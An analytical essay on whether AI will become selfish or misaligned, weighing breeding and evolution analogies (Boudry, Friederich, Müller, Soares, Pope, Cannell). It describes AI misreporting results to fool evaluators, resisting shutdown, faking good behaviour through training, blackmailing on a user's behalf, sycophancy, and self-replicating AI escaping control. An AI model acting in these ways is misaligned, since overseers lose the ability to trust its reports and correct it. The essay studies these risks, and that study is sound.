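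Boudry and Friederich give two other reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways. Engineers also understand a reactor far better than they understand a neural network. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but the potatoes hadn't become selfish. This is a fair answer to the claim that opaque AI must be selfish, though such AI could still be dangerous without being selfish.

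### Could AI deceive its breeders?

One objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this if it understood its situation, but they think the objection comes close to arguing in a circle, because it assumes the AI is already selfish. Natural selection could explain that selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never noticed and selected against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

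Selection could also favour deception in an AI with no selfish aims. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide which ones receive resources. If deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception.

Suppose one coding model solves 70 of 100 problems and reports the other 30 as failures. A second model solves 68 and presents five wrong answers as correct. An evaluator who can't spot the five credits the second model with 73 and chooses it. This can happen without either model having a motive to be chosen. If developers build the next generation from the winner and repeat the process, deceptiveness can accumulate gradually, much as Boudry and Friederich say a Darwinian account requires.

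This would not be selfishness in their full sense, because a model can mislead evaluators without wanting to survive. But it shows that people can breed for a trait none of them wants. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgment. Developers can do that for arithmetic, but it is much harder for legal advice.

### If AI goes feral

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs would develop something like an animal's drive to survive and dominate if they began copying themselves unsupervised and competed for money and computing time over many generations. An animal goes feral in a similar way, when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates again. The two philosophers illustrate the danger with "Robotic Park", an imaginary army project from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle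 for control of a factory, and the winners get to build more of their kind. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that AIs will escape through human error.

They doubt that blind selection would drive AI development for long even then. Sufficiently intelligent AIs could plan their own development and would seem to have little reason to leave it to trial and error. People already control much of biological evolution. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals.

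But an AI that designs its successors to suit its own goals is outside human control, just as a blindly evolving one is. The comparison with dogs gives no reason to expect such an AI to be friendly, because human breeders made dogs friendly. Lo and Zhao consider whether AI that behaves well under human control would continue to do so after that control ended.

Boudry and Friederich disagree about AI risk more broadly. In the post on their paper, Boudry says that Friederich is much more worried than he is. Working together made Friederich a little less worried about evolution, though still worried about other catastrophes, and made Boudry take evolutionary scenarios a little more seriously.

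### Why AI might have no drive to survive

Thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the survival instinct that domestic animals inherited from their wild ancestors. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that AI has no such instinct to remove.

A living thing has to maintain itself or it dies. Unlike a river that is drying up, a thirsty animal goes looking for water. Organisms that were bad at looking after themselves died out, and the survivors have internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they reject a bad action before natural selection eliminates the animal that tried it.

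A language model doesn't maintain itself. If its data centre loses power, the model stops until staff restart it. Heylighen argues that AI has developed under pressure from users' demands, so it has become good at satisfying people rather than at surviving. Training automates much of this selection, because developers reinforce the responses that people approve of instead of waiting for customers to abandon a bad product. The resulting model has "acquired preferences", meaning it favours some answers over others, but no inherent drive that would give it a stake in the outcome.

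The same pressure makes chatbots sycophantic. Heylighen reports that some have encouraged users' delusions, and that people have developed psychosis or killed themselves as a result. An AI with no aims of its own could also do harm while pursuing a user's aims. If asked to save someone's job, it might look for material to blackmail the boss. Heylighen expects better training to prevent such obvious wrongs, and thinks models already tend to give ethical answers because the people who wrote their training text mostly hold ordinary moral views.

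Heylighen makes a good case that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a survival instinct. But AI may still acquire something similar in another way. If models absorb moral values from human writing, they may also absorb the fear of death and the habit of lying to avoid punishment, since people often write about those too. Users' demands could have a similar effect. A customer who gives an agent a week's work wants it to recover from crashes and find ways round obstacles, and an agent that is good at this may look very much like one that resists being switched off.

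### The exchange of July 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues criticised Boudry and Friederich for assuming that someone has overall control of copying. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify the model and pass it on. Boudry quotes their view that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its model might then select for engagement or for skill at evading filters, and hostile users might select for the ability to attack.

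Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers bred many different crops and dogs through thousands of separate decisions, without a central programme. If the people selecting AIs also want different things, AIs are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. He compares AI bred for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from people seeking profit.

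Boudry is right that AI development isn't blind evolution. But the example of cigarettes makes human selection less reassuring, because they harm the people who buy them. And AI may not become as varied as dogs, because dog breeders had different aims, while nearly all AI customers want systems that can do more with less supervision.

The two sides also disagree about how to classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves and the more successful versions go on to produce more. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people are still doing the breeding, because the agents succeed by scoring well on coding tests that people chose.

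He condensed these arguments into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They quote his complaint that they overstate "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime", then defend their view that breeding could go wrong even under human control.

Their first reason is that breeders of complex AI see only its outward behaviour. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks. Testers who try it on 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, they can expect about ten catastrophes daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting by outward behaviour carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did it for millennia. They had an advantage over AI developers, though,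 because a dog's hidden flaw is confined to one animal, while a model's is in every copy.

Müller and colleagues add that the more useful an AI is, the harder it is to control. Boudry's counter-example is chess programs, which programmers have selected for ability for decades. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can improve without learning anything about the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich themselves observe that such a program lacks information about what it is or how people trained it, and that companies have strong incentives to build AI that has this information. An agent that handles negotiations or computer security improves partly by learning how to outwit people and get past their defences.

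They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry replies that language models produce only the appearance of deception. A moth whose markings fool predators leaves more offspring, so the genes for those markings spread. He argues that a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That would be true if developers ignored how released models performed, but when they use customers' ratings to choose or train the next version, a model that fools customers can shape its successors, as in Harris's model.

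Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, citing the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. Boudry objects that caution can also lead to deaths. He blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched Golden Rice would have prevented. But he allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify a special rule.

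This disagreement matters more for some policies than for others. Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, which would probably have few downsides for society. The "absolute and complete" central control over reproduction that Szathmáry's institute calls for would have much larger downsides, because it would affect everyone who downloads and modifies an open model.

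### How near is uncontrolled replication?

Both sides think that evolution without human control would be dangerous and is fundamentally different from breeding. Boudry even expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to that point and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They argue that this makes uncontrolled evolution possible, although the ability itself did not evolve. Boudry points to computer viruses, which he considers the closest thing to feral AI so far. Viruses have been copying themselves without permission for decades, and some alter their own code to evade detection, but defenders have kept up well enough to prevent a real catastrophe. He expects a similar arms race with feral AIs, in which people would use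 docile AIs to hunt them down.

Computer viruses show that unauthorised copying needn't lead to disaster. They are a weaker guide to AI that can improve itself, because a virus that scrambles its code to avoid detection isn't learning to do anything new. An AI agent that can program could rewrite itself, test the result and keep what works. Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That would apply to AIs that needed people to keep their computers running. AIs that didn't need people would be competitors, and Boudry notes that early humans drove several large animals to extinction. He thinks people would be better placed than those animals, because domesticated AIs would be on people's side.

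*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry thought the comparison overblown, because the ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They had meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have reduced the danger.

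Rana and Singh offer a way to make the question of distance more precise. They would check an AI system, including its tools and memory, for five things:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions.
- Something changes those features, such as retraining or self-modification.
- Some pressure, such as profit or the need to avoid detection, favours certain versions over others.
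- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The copying experiments mainly concern the first and last of the five items. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but people set the tests. For AI to go feral in the way both sides fear, one system would need all five items and would have to continue for many generations without anyone stopping it.

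They also differ on how long that would take. Boudry writes that an AI would need thousands of generations of blind selection before it wanted to survive or dominate, though in *What Does AI Want?* he writes of millions. Szathmáry's institute expects AI to evolve faster and more efficiently than organisms, partly through Lamarckian inheritance. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years.

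## What human evolution is said to show about training

Boudry and Hendrycks disagree about what happens when many AI systems compete to be copied. People who use the training analogy treat human evolution as a completed training run and look at what the resulting minds want.

Natural selection favoured genes that spread. Yet the people carrying those genes want food, sex, status and friendship, and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

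### Adaptations and fitness

The biology behind this comes from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), who argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that past selection, not present conditions, explains every adaptation. An adaptation is an inherited feature that became common because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce, such as the human taste for sugar. If an animal's behaviour helps it reproduce today, that is because present conditions happen to resemble those its ancestors lived in.

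Elsewhere they conclude that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, passed the line on to people who study AI. A fitness-maximiser would choose lunch by working out how each option would affect the number of its descendants, while an adaptation-executer eats what tastes good. For hunter-gatherers who often went hungry and lived on foods such as apples and roast rabbit, both methods would usually lead to the same lunch, but in a town full of cheap chocolate they usually lead to different ones.

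Tooby and Cosmides criticised colleagues who explained behaviour by showing that it maximises fitness now. They think this mistake comes naturally because parts of the mind do pursue goals and selection looks a little like goal-seeking. People therefore go from saying that evolution maximises fitness to saying that organisms try to.

In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky considers why selection never produced a direct desire to spread one's genes. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, and a desire to maximise fitness would have been useless to an ancestor who couldn't work out what raised it, while hunger and lust worked straight away.

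### From evolution to trained networks

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) put the comparison in machine learning terms. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by some standard stored inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in only as a result of a person's search for a good design. A trained network might also follow useful habits without searching. But if training produces a network that does search, there are two optimisers, the training algorithm and the network. They call this network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". The standard it searches by may differ from the score used in training.

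In the comparison with evolution, plants are like the networks that only follow useful habits. Human brains are mesa-optimizers, which search for plans using standards of their own, so people can do things that no ancestor did, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy example. Suppose developers train an agent to find its way through mazes, rewarding it whenever it reaches a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent that aims for red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will go to the furniture instead of a door. Researchers have since produced failures of this kind in experiments.

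Developers can therefore fail in two ways. The score may not capture what they intend (the outer alignment problem), or the network's own aim may not match the score (the inner alignment problem). Human evolution illustrates only the inner problem, since nobody intended anything by natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison with evolution to survive "intense scrutiny". They offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that the inner problem can occur.

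In 2022, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same analogy in *A central AI alignment problem* to forecast that some AI will eventually become good at things far outside its training. Humans did this when they landed on the Moon, although natural selection had never selected for rocket engineering. He expects the AI's good behaviour to fail at the same moment, and calls this the "sharp left turn". In his account, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes. Humans can, but instead of starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes, they invented condoms.

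Soares imagines a company whose AIs follow instructions in video games, let their operators remove them from play, and answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable, and the training that made it accept being switched off stops working, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal it might have.

Soares expects ability to carry over when good aims don't, because every mind learns the same lessons from the world about how to think. For example, an engineer with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for. Learning to think well doesn't settle what to aim at, and Soares sees nothing comparable that would bring an AI's aims into line with those of its developers.

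Developers can supply such a force themselves, as long as they can tell when an aim is wrong and can keep training the system. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. But he says in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, and admits that people who doubt his view may go on doubting it until it is too late. This leaves little that could count as early evidence from AI itself, so his argument relies heavily on the example of human evolution.

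Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they point out that early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection made them like the taste of sugar rather than want energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which has the taste without the energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly find that drugging them gets the most approval. Or it might acquire a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped in their original environment became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

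Some of the book's examples are weaker than others. One is the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier to catch but also attracts mates, so it is a surprising way of achieving fitness and not a departure from it. Another is sucralose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that where food is plentiful, obesity is bad for health and fertility. A sweetener without calories therefore brings people closer to what evolution favoured.

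These examples work better as evidence that the results of selection are hard to predict. The economist Robin Hanson reads the book this way in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He paraphrases the book's core claim as saying that someone who knows how selection or training produced a mind still knows little about what it will want in other conditions. "Little" seems too strong. Someone who knew only what early humans ate could not have predicted sucralose, but might well have guessed that people would like sweet and fatty food more than was good for them.

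### The argument in steps

The argument common to these works runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection among human ancestors favoured whatever spread their genes.
2. It produced minds that want things which used to go with spreading genes, such as sex and sweet food, and not the spreading itself.
3. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they pursued those things in ways that no longer spread their genes.
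4. Training resembles selection in the relevant way, because it changes the inside of a system according to how well its outward behaviour scores.
5. A capable AI will therefore probably want things that went with a high score in training. Once it has enough power, it will pursue them in ways that its makers never intended.

Steps 1 to 3 are about humans and step 5 is a prediction about AI, so the argument depends on step 4 to connect them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend step 4 by saying that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce a required behaviour, though they accept that the processes also differ.

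Even if step 4 is right, the word "probably" in step 5 needs support. Evolution has produced one species that can build rockets. One case is enough to prove that a process sometimes gives a certain result, but it is very weak evidence of how often that happens.

Step 5 also relies on the assumption that an AI that doesn't adopt its score as a goal will disappoint its makers, but it can fail to adopt the score and still please them. Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' ratings and it ends up caring about the users instead of the ratings. Its goal would differ from its score, much as human goals differ from fitness, but its makers would be delighted. Predicting disaster from the human case therefore also requires an argument that what an AI ends up wanting is likely to be bad for people.

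### Eight billion people

Some people also dispute steps 2 and 3. Humans may or may not count as a failure by evolution's measure, depending on whether one looks at the number of people so far, what individuals want, or how they behave in conditions their ancestors never faced.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) gives humans a score of more than 10,000 for evolutionary success, compared with 1 for a typical species of great ape. He thinks Soares mistakenly criticises one detail of evolution's design while ignoring how well the whole design works. In Cannell's view, it doesn't matter that many individuals never have children if the species thrives. He adds that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, there should be ruins left by some that died out, such as cities built by early relatives of the elephant.

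The missing ruins are weak evidence, because they would also be missing if no earlier species had been that intelligent. Cannell himself notes that humans wouldn't be here to discuss this if their own ancestors had failed in this way.

The main reply, from commenters on his post, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, and such genes can be bad for the species. Suppose each member of a stable population leaves one offspring on average, and a new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers. Suppose the gene also harms the whole population as it spreads, for instance by making carriers foul the water supply, and cuts everyone's offspring by 20% once all of them carry it. The gene will still take over, because carriers always do better than non-carriers. Once every animal carries it, each leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88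 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% every generation.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups, which gives some protection against such genes, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. He may be right that humans are a success, but if selection was never for population size, as the commenters' example suggests, then a large population doesn't show that humans turned out as selection "intended".

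Katja Grace, who also studies AI risk, suggests a broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). She argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that humans may exist for a very long time and across many galaxies. She finds humans surprisingly well aligned, given that their urges are suited to life 200,000 years ago.

One commenter replied that survival and expansion are useful for nearly any goal, so we should expect humans to pursue them. This is probably the best answer to Cannell too. People who wanted only music and good food would still need farms, medicine and safe homes, so their numbers would grow. An AI with the wrong aims would have the same reasons to survive and spread, but not the same reasons to be good to people.

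### What people would trade

Soares is more interested in motives. In another post from 2022, he imagines an offer to kill you and replace you with something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this abhorrent, though to a true fitness-maximiser it would be about the best offer imaginable. He also doubts that anyone would give up enjoying beautiful scenery for a calculating module that was better at finding safe places to live.

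Refusing these offers shows that people care about things other than their genes, which Cannell doesn't need to deny. A harder objection to answer is that many people want children and love them a great deal once they have them, which looks like at least partial success. AIs that cared about humans even partly might treat them well.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, another page on the book's website. They observe that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a fitness-maximiser would pay the bank, and that most tyrants never used their power to have thousands of children. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing the child's personality. They expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept it if it were safe and cheap. They conclude that parents love their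 children and not their children's genes.

The sperm banks are a good example, although people also pay a lot for fertility treatment, often because they want a child who is genetically theirs. The thought experiment is less decisive because it relies on a guess about what parents would do. Assuming that guess is correct, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI that cared about friendliness only as much as people care about genes would invent an empty substitute for it.

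One could just as well compare people to the children in the thought experiment, whose parents give up the DNA and keep the child because they love the child. An AI that felt about humans as those parents feel about their children would be a fairly good outcome, even if it cared nothing for its training score. The human case includes both kinds of caring, and it doesn't show which kind training would produce.

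### Falling birth rates

Recent fertility figures are the best evidence of how people behave in new conditions. The latest full edition of the United Nations population estimates, from 2024, puts global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Global population to peak this century*. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. In 1950 every country was above that level, according to IFFS Lens, an atlas built on the UN data. Now 131 of 237 countries and areas are below it, and about 68% of the world's people live in them, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026). In the United States the rate has fallen to a record low of 1.6, as Chamie (2026) reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*.

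Global fertility has probably already dropped below the replacement rate, according to an August 2026 study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick described in IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The two researchers also caution, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, that the exact year fertility crossed the replacement rate is within the margin of error.

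Despite these figures, people may now leave almost as many surviving children as their ancestors did. For most of history the human population grew very slowly, so the average woman can't have had many more than two children who lived to become parents. She gave birth to more, but many died. People in rich countries could now raise many more children than that, but they choose not to. The usual complaint, as Grace puts it, is that families in such a rich age ought to have fifty children.

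Tooby and Cosmides's theory easily explains this. When sex usually led to pregnancy, a desire for sex and a tendency to love babies were enough to produce children, and a separate wish for a large family would have added little. Reliable contraception let people have sex without having babies, and ancestral selection could not have prepared anyone for it. Cannell objects that people have used some form of condom for at least 5,000 years. But a method that few people use, or that often fails, puts much less selective pressure on a population than the pill does.

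Selection hasn't stopped, however. If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, their descendants will become more common. If they raised three children for every two that others raised, they would spread as fast as the variant in the earlier calculation, from 10% of the population to about 86% in ten generations, or 250 to 300 years. The real change would probably be slower, because this assumes that every child inherits the wish, and culture also strongly influences family size. Cannell sees this kind of correction as one of evolution's safeguards, but it is slow compared with human technology, which changes every few decades.

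Developers could correct an AI by retraining it, much faster than evolution could correct humans, provided they notice the problem and still control the system. The sharp left turn is partly a prediction that they won't be able to.

It can also be unclear what counts as failure in new conditions. So far, selection in animals has rewarded only genes made of DNA. If people replaced their DNA with something more durable, one could say that they had abandoned evolution's goal or that they had achieved it by better means. One of Grace's commenters argues that neither answer is more correct, since both fit everything that selection has rewarded so far. Hubinger's maze is easier to judge because its designers can say that the intended goal was doors.

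### One AI or many

Cannell and Soares also have different futures in mind. In the discussion of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue about Cannell's post, Cannell accepted that counting the whole species would be the wrong comparison if a single AI suddenly took over the world. A closer comparison would be giving one medieval person magical powers to remake the world as they wished. He thought there was a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure, which he agreed left a high risk of disaster.

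But Cannell expects many AIs to share power. He argues that if each cares at least slightly about people, their conflicting selfish aims will cancel out and their shared concern for people will determine what they do together.

This works only if the AIs act together. Suppose 10,000 AIs each give a weight of 1% to human welfare and 99% to a project that no other AI cares about. If they pool their resources and maximise the total of what they all value, a unit of computing power spent on people counts for 0.01 to each of them, or 100 altogether, while a unit spent on any one project counts for 0.99, so they should spend everything on people. If each AI spends its resources separately, it spends everything on its own project, because a unit spent there counts for 0.99 to it and a unit spent on people counts for only 0.01.

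## How training a neural network differs from evolution

The argument from human evolution depends on its fourth step, that training resembles natural selection in the way that matters. Critics object that the two processes adjust different things using different information, and that these differences explain why people don't care much about their genes. If the critics are right, human evolution is weak evidence about AI.

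### A genome is not a brain

Natural selection changes which genes are common. Genes guide the growth of a brain with certain drives, and the brain then learns from experience, so selection affects its connections only indirectly. The genome couldn't list a person's wants in detail, since it has about three billion letters and an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Gradient training adjusts a network's connections directly. If a chatbot gives a rude answer in training, the algorithm can change the weights that produced it, whereas natural selection could act against rudeness in people only if rude people had fewer children.

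The AI researcher Quintin Pope builds on this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won a first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Pope tries to explain why human abilities rose sharply while human brains barely changed, because Soares relies on that rise to forecast a sudden jump in AI ability.

Pope's explanation is that, before people could teach their children, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Teaching allowed some of that learning to survive. Even if culture kept only a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would build up roughly 100,000 times faster than it could through genes, without any individual brain having to become suddenly cleverer.

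AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models, deleting each one and keeping only a slight change to the design. Each new model may start from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old work would add little. If each run uses ten times as much computing power as the one before, all the earlier runs together used about a ninth as much as the newest.

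Pope argues that developers would repeat the human jump for the same reasons only if they built a learner whose own training signal left out human values, gave it about a billion times more optimisation than they applied to it from outside, and then never intervened. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other manufacturers would learn nothing from that about building safe fuel tanks.

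He makes a similar objection about aims, against the usual story that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then "deployed" them in cities, where they misbehaved. Nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. Each brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two networks of the same design that developers trained on different data. No one would be surprised if those networks behaved differently.

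Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the jump in human abilities, and most safety methods to keep working through them. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance (88 pairs in all), though he wants researchers to check. He worries more about AI that picks its own training data, because models get their values mainly from data.

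Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks Pope's conditions are much stricter than necessary. In his view, a learner inside a system is dangerous whether or not anyone built it deliberately, and it needs only enough of an advantage to escape control, not a billionfold one. He also argues that evolution never stopped intervening. Celibate religious communities, for example, stayed small because their members had no children, but culture now changes too fast for such corrections to keep up.

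Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two routes to rapid progress closely resemble human culture. In his view, AIs that improve the training of other AIs are doing what people did when they got better at teaching. He doesn't see why it should reassure anyone if people's values depend on the details of what each generation learns, since developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods.

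He rejects the word "no" in Pope's title too. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years while people consciously tried to spread their genes, a sharp left turn in AI would surely have seemed less likely, so what actually happened must make it seem more likely. This reasoning is right for someone who can't explain the human jump, but the human record adds no evidence for someone who can explain it and knows that the explanation doesn't apply to AI. Most people are somewhere in between. For example, if the human record would otherwise raise a person's estimate of a sharp left turn from 20% to 40%, but that person is 80% sure that Pope's explanation is correct and irrelevant to AI, the estimate should rise only to 24%.

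Eighty per cent may be too high. Young chimpanzees learn from their elders how to crack nuts, but chimpanzee culture hasn't accumulated as human culture has, so something about human minds must have made that possible. One commenter on Pope's essay points to a second acceleration, when farming societies pulled far ahead of foragers with the same kind of brain. Pope's account of lost learning doesn't obviously explain this later acceleration.

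Adjusting the circuits directly also has limits. Developers can't find the part of a network that holds its aims and set it to the right value. The algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good score. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, an agent that pursues red things scores well, so the algorithm doesn't correct it. Gradient training is therefore more precise than natural selection only at correcting faults that affect the score.

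### Faint signals and missing concepts

Reproductive success contains very little information about how to live. A life produces a few surviving children, or none, and luck accounts for much of the difference. Next-word training gives feedback on every word and shows which way to adjust each weight. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out, in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, that a breeder or a wild population has to wait for a useful mutation.

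Natural selection was also handicapped because it can only favour traits that vary. No ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could have valued it slightly more than the neighbours did. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another recent critique, says it was impossible for genes to build a brain that would come to want something so abstract in every environment it might grow up in. Evolution's failure at this is very weak evidence about whether developers will fail at something easier. Hubinger and colleagues noted the same difference in 2019, when they wrote that evolution had to pass its instructions through DNA, which can carry only limited information, and that early humans' senses gave them no information about genes.

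Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty, kindness and human welfare from ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 could already give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness. Because a model already has the concept developers want it to care about, they only need to connect that concept to its behaviour, which looks easier than creating the concept.

It is possible to understand a goal without having it. *Selective breeding* concedes that a model could memorise a full description of its intended values and still play a malicious character. Similarly, biologists have understood genetic fitness for decades without making it their purpose in life. Critics can fairly say that this knowledge came too late to shape human drives, whereas a language model has the relevant concepts while developers are still training it.

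But a model that can represent what its developers want can also represent how they will score it and what they will do if they dislike the result. Such a model might behave well just long enough to get through training, which no human ancestor could have done to get past natural selection. This difference from evolution makes AI look more dangerous than the human case as well as more promising.

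The training signal's advantage over natural selection also depends on the training method. If an agent takes 10,000 actions over a week and then gets a single number because its program failed a test, the number doesn't show which action was the mistake. Developers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but reinforcement learning on long tasks is still closer to evolution in this respect than next-word prediction is.

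### Developers can look ahead

Developers can test a model, inspect it and train it again if it is acquiring the wrong values, whereas evolution had no way to correct an individual child's values as they formed. Developers also choose what the model learns from. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* contrasts this with the human brain, whose reward system is largely fixed and sometimes makes lying or cruelty feel good. A developer who discovers that training rewards cruelty can change the reward.

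The essay therefore compares training to dog breeding, as Boudry and Friederich did, but applies the comparison to a single model's aims. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face gives them a strong surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. They turned out well by the breeders' standard. That might not hold if dogs became superintelligent, because they might keep their love of owners and still decide to replace people with better ones.

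There is also practical evidence for optimism. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the character Simplicia complains that her opponent won't accept that people can train for something and get it, although developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. She has a point about performance, since networks trained to recognise tumours do recognise them. The dispute is over what a more general system would do in situations that its developers couldn't test.

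Mowshowitz thinks that relying on tests of current systems "assumes the conclusion", because the sharp left turn is a prediction that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones. He allows that good results are some evidence, since the tests could have gone badly. Researchers could learn more than a single test shows by applying the same safety method to a series of increasingly capable models. If it worked less well each time, that would be evidence against Pope's optimism. Consistent results would support him, though the method could still fail at a level of ability that no model had yet reached.

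Evolution could fail billions of times, because the species carried on when a badly wired animal died, whereas the developers of a very powerful AI might not get a second attempt. Their foresight also helps only if they use it. Mowshowitz remarks of Pope's landmines that if the company responsible had also dominated the car market, buyers would have learned something important about whether to trust companies.

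### Is fitness what evolution selects for?

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. In an essay alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

Sotala explains this by imagining that he breeds moths for pale wings. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "pale" gene, 48 have one pale copy and one dark, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds from all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, which gives him 36, 36 and 8 parents. If each parent passes on 100 copies of the gene, the original 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark ones become 2,600. The pale gene's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, the dark gene's is 2,600/80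 = 32.5, and the pale share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Sotala wants pale moths, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly he favours them, so it would be strange to say that he is optimising for fitness.

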